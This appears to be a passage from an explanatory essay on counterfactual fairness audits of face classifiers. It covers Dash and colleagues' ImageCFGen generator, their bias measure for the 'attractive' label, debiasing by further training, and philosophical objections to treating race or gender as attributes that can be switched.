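The ratings captured only some of the generator's side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably hid any effect of long hair on errors for men. Turning a darker-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis couldn't adjust for them. They may have made darker-skinned women artificially easy to classify, which would weaken the study's main finding that darker skin made no difference.

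### ImageCFGen

The studies so far edit attributes without modelling how one affects another. Dash and colleagues built a generator, ImageCFGen, that includes such relationships. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to those it influences. "Young", for example, has an arrow to "grey hair". The program then learns from the data how strong each influence is, in the form

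$$\text{grey hair} = g(\text{young}, \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for everything else that affects whether a person's hair is grey.

Making a counterfactual for a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$ takes three steps, which follow Pearl's procedure:

1. **Infer.** The encoder $E$ estimates $z = E(x, a)$, which describes what the attributes leave out, such as pose and background. The program also estimates $\epsilon$ for this person.
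2. **Set.** It gives the chosen attribute its new value and cuts any arrows leading into it.
3. **Regenerate.** It updates the attributes further down the graph, keeping each $\epsilon$ as it was, and the generator $G$ draws the new face from $z$ and the updated attributes $a_c$.

The edited image is $x_c = G(E(x,a), a_c)$. The generator can't reproduce a photograph exactly even with the attributes unchanged, so comparing $x_c$ with the original would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of imperfect copying. Dash and colleagues therefore compare $x_c$ with the reconstruction $x_r = G(E(x,a), a)$, which has the same copying errors.

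The edits could be checked against known answers only for handwritten digits. In that dataset, thicker strokes are also brighter, and thickening a digit with ImageCFGen did brighten it. ImageCFGen's errors were comparable to those of DeepSCM, an earlier causal method, though somewhat larger for thickness and smaller for brightness. For faces, 66 people saw ten pairs of pictures, each with one edit and one reconstruction, and tried to pick the edit. They averaged 5.15 correct, about the same as guessing. The edits therefore looked no more artificial than the reconstructions, but the test couldn't show whether an edit had changed only what it was supposed to.

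### What the audit of "attractive" found

Dash and colleagues define bias with respect to an edit as

$$\text{bias} = p(0\to1) - p(1\to0),$$

where $p(0\to1)$ is the share of all faces whose label changes from "not attractive" to "attractive", and $p(1\to0)$ is the share that changes the other way. Giving faces brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6 percent of the labels, and 94.2 percent of those changes were towards "attractive". In every 1,000 faces, about 175 gained the label and 11 lost it, so the bias is

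$$0.186 \times (0.942 - 0.058) = 0.164 .$$

| Change | Labels changed (%) | Share of changes towards "attractive" (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3 | 43.6 | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2 | 49.8 | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3 | 58.6 | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0 | 93.7 | 0.158 |
| Blonde hair | 11.5 | 41.3 | −0.020 |
| Blonde hair and pale skin | 15.5 | 73.8 | 0.073 |
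| Brown hair | 9.9 | 70.4 | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6 | 94.2 | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6 | 52.6 | 0.005 |

They treat values above 0.05 as significant, and only the three edits with pale skin exceed it. The table has no row for pale skin alone. Subtracting each hair colour's bias from the bias with pale skin added leaves 0.140 for black hair, 0.123 for brown and 0.093 for blonde. These are rough estimates, because faces that already had an attribute dropped out of its test, but they all point the same way. (The paper's text reverses the direction for blonde hair with pale skin, but the positive bias in its table agrees with the other two.)

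Brightening the whole picture changed more labels than any other edit, but it changed them almost equally often in each direction. The classifier's bias toward pale skin is therefore unlikely to be just a bias toward lighter pictures.

The comparison doesn't support the wider claim about perturbation methods, because nobody proposes mirroring or brightening as an explanation of a classifier. The results show that attribute edits can detect a response to pale skin, but not how much of that response an occlusion map or a smallest-change search would have found.

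Dash and colleagues also did not edit gender or race, which they give as examples of concepts that perturbation methods miss. They criticise an earlier causal graph that drew arrows from gender to smiling and narrow eyes. They did edit CelebA's "pale skin" attribute, but that isn't a label for race, and the edits only made skin paler.

The graph also had no effect on these main results, because the hair and skin attributes have no arrows between them. Setting one leaves the others unchanged, much as in the methods without a graph. The graph did matter in a separate test of age, where making a face older could also add grey hair, glasses or a receding hairline. Making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087.

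### Training the bias away

Edited faces can also serve as training material. Dash and colleagues continued training the classifier with an extra penalty whenever a face and its edited version received different raw scores:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary error} + \lambda\,\bigl(s(x_r) - s(x_c)\bigr)^2,$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. For brown hair with pale skin, the bias fell from 0.154 to 0.012. (This comparison puts the original classifier at 0.154, slightly below the 0.164 in the main results.) For black hair with pale skin it fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and for blonde hair with pale skin it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy barely moved, from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

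This is a large improvement with little downside, but the same generator made the edits used for both training and testing. The classifier may have learned to ignore pale skin in general, or only pale skin as ImageCFGen renders it. Testing on edits from another generator would help show which.

Shukla's 2025 thesis includes a related method for reducing bias that uses attribute-specific adversarial examples as counterfactuals. The method doesn't need a generator to produce a convincing woman or man, so it avoids adding unwanted beards or earrings, but people can't tell from the image which attribute changed.

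The thesis also applies the method to image generators. Its framework TIBET makes counterfactual changes to the prompt and compares the resulting pictures, for instance to measure gender stereotypes in occupations. Changing "a nurse" to "a male nurse" alters one detail and leaves the rest of the prompt the same, just as changing the name on an application does. Li and colleagues' AI agent used the same approach in 2025, generating and editing pictures to look for planted biases.

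### Counterfactual fairness

The standard behind many of these audits comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a protected attribute $A$, other observed features $X$ and unobserved background factors $U$,

$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\bigr) = P\bigl(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\bigr)$$

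for every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$. Both sides condition on the same actual person. Only the value of $A$ changes, along with whatever $A$ causes.

In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let a driver's liking for red be $X = U + A$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others. Two drivers with $U = 2$, one from each group, have $X = 3$ and $X = 2$. If the insurer ignores race and sets prices by $X$, the first driver pays more for the same risk. If it uses race to calculate $X - A$, it recovers $U$ and charges both drivers equally. Leaving out a protected attribute to prevent unfairness can therefore cause it.

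The surest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence. An image classifier can hardly do that, because race and gender affect pixels all over a face. An audit can only test whether race and gender affect the classifier's output.

Dash and colleagues argue in an appendix that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, assuming a perfect generator. But zero bias by their formula doesn't guarantee this, because label changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Brightening the images changed the label of almost one face in five, yet the measured bias was only −0.001. Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition of counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, so the share of changed labels is at least as relevant as the bias.

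### Which world to compare with

Applying the definition requires deciding what else would have been different if the sensitive attribute had been different. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) says that a counterfactual sample must include the changes that the sensitive attribute would have caused. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to the actual world.

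A causal graph records such a choice, but the data can't fully justify it. Dash and colleagues list their reliance on an accurate graph as a limitation. They acknowledge that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment, yet differ on what would have happened to a particular person. But methods without a graph also make assumptions, only less openly. A generator that adds grey hair whenever it ages a face relies on a correlation, and Denton and colleagues warn against reading any causal knowledge into it. An auditor can at least run the audit under several graphs and report whether the conclusion changes.

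### Whether race and gender can be switched

A deeper objection is that no generator, however precise, could change a person's race or gender and nothing else. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that it is a mistake to look for discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people. Her objection is about what race is, whereas most earlier critics had worried that nobody can manipulate a person's race in practice.

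*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains this using the example of religion. In a causal graph, arrows might run from "Catholic" to attending Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the Pope's authority. Causal analysis requires that we can cut any one arrow and leave the others intact, and that "Catholic" keeps its meaning even if we cut them all. But these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, just as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule, which is no longer water if it loses one.

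They make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. The gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal analysis holds the department fixed to measure any remaining "direct effect" of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society, so holding the department fixed removes part of what the analysis is meant to study.

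Face audits run into this problem when they hold hair and makeup constant. Balakrishnan and colleagues measure the effect of gender that remains after adjusting for hair length, makeup and facial hair. Joo and Kärkkäinen measure the effect of gender as it shows in the facial skin. Both quantities are well defined, but calling either one "the effect of gender" overstates what the experiment measured.

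Denton and colleagues reply that they edit observable features, such as a beard, that neither constitute a social group nor follow from belonging to one. Others treat race as a bundle of parts and study them one at a time, which is roughly what an audit of skin tone does. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) relays the objection that going further, by equating race with skin type, misrepresents something socially constructed.

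Another reply is to redefine the question in terms of perception. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference treats the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates it with racial discrimination in the sense of disparate treatment. The focus on perceived race suits image classifiers well, because a classifier has access only to the person's appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues take this approach when they define every attribute as what a casual observer would report seeing.

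The finding that paler skin raised the "attractive" score stands despite the philosophical objection, because it doesn't depend on a theory of race. But the objection limits what an audit can show when changing skin tone has no effect. The classifier may still respond to hairstyles, facial features or dress that people associate with a race, and an audit that holds those fixed won't detect it.

The objection also applies to concluding from a measured effect that a classifier discriminates. Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling an act discriminatory means judging it as well as describing it, which requires an account of what the category means socially and a moral theory of what is fair. Dash and colleagues' audit also depends on such judgements. Its formula treats bangs and pale skin alike, but a bias of 0.16 for bangs would have been seen as odd rather than unfair.
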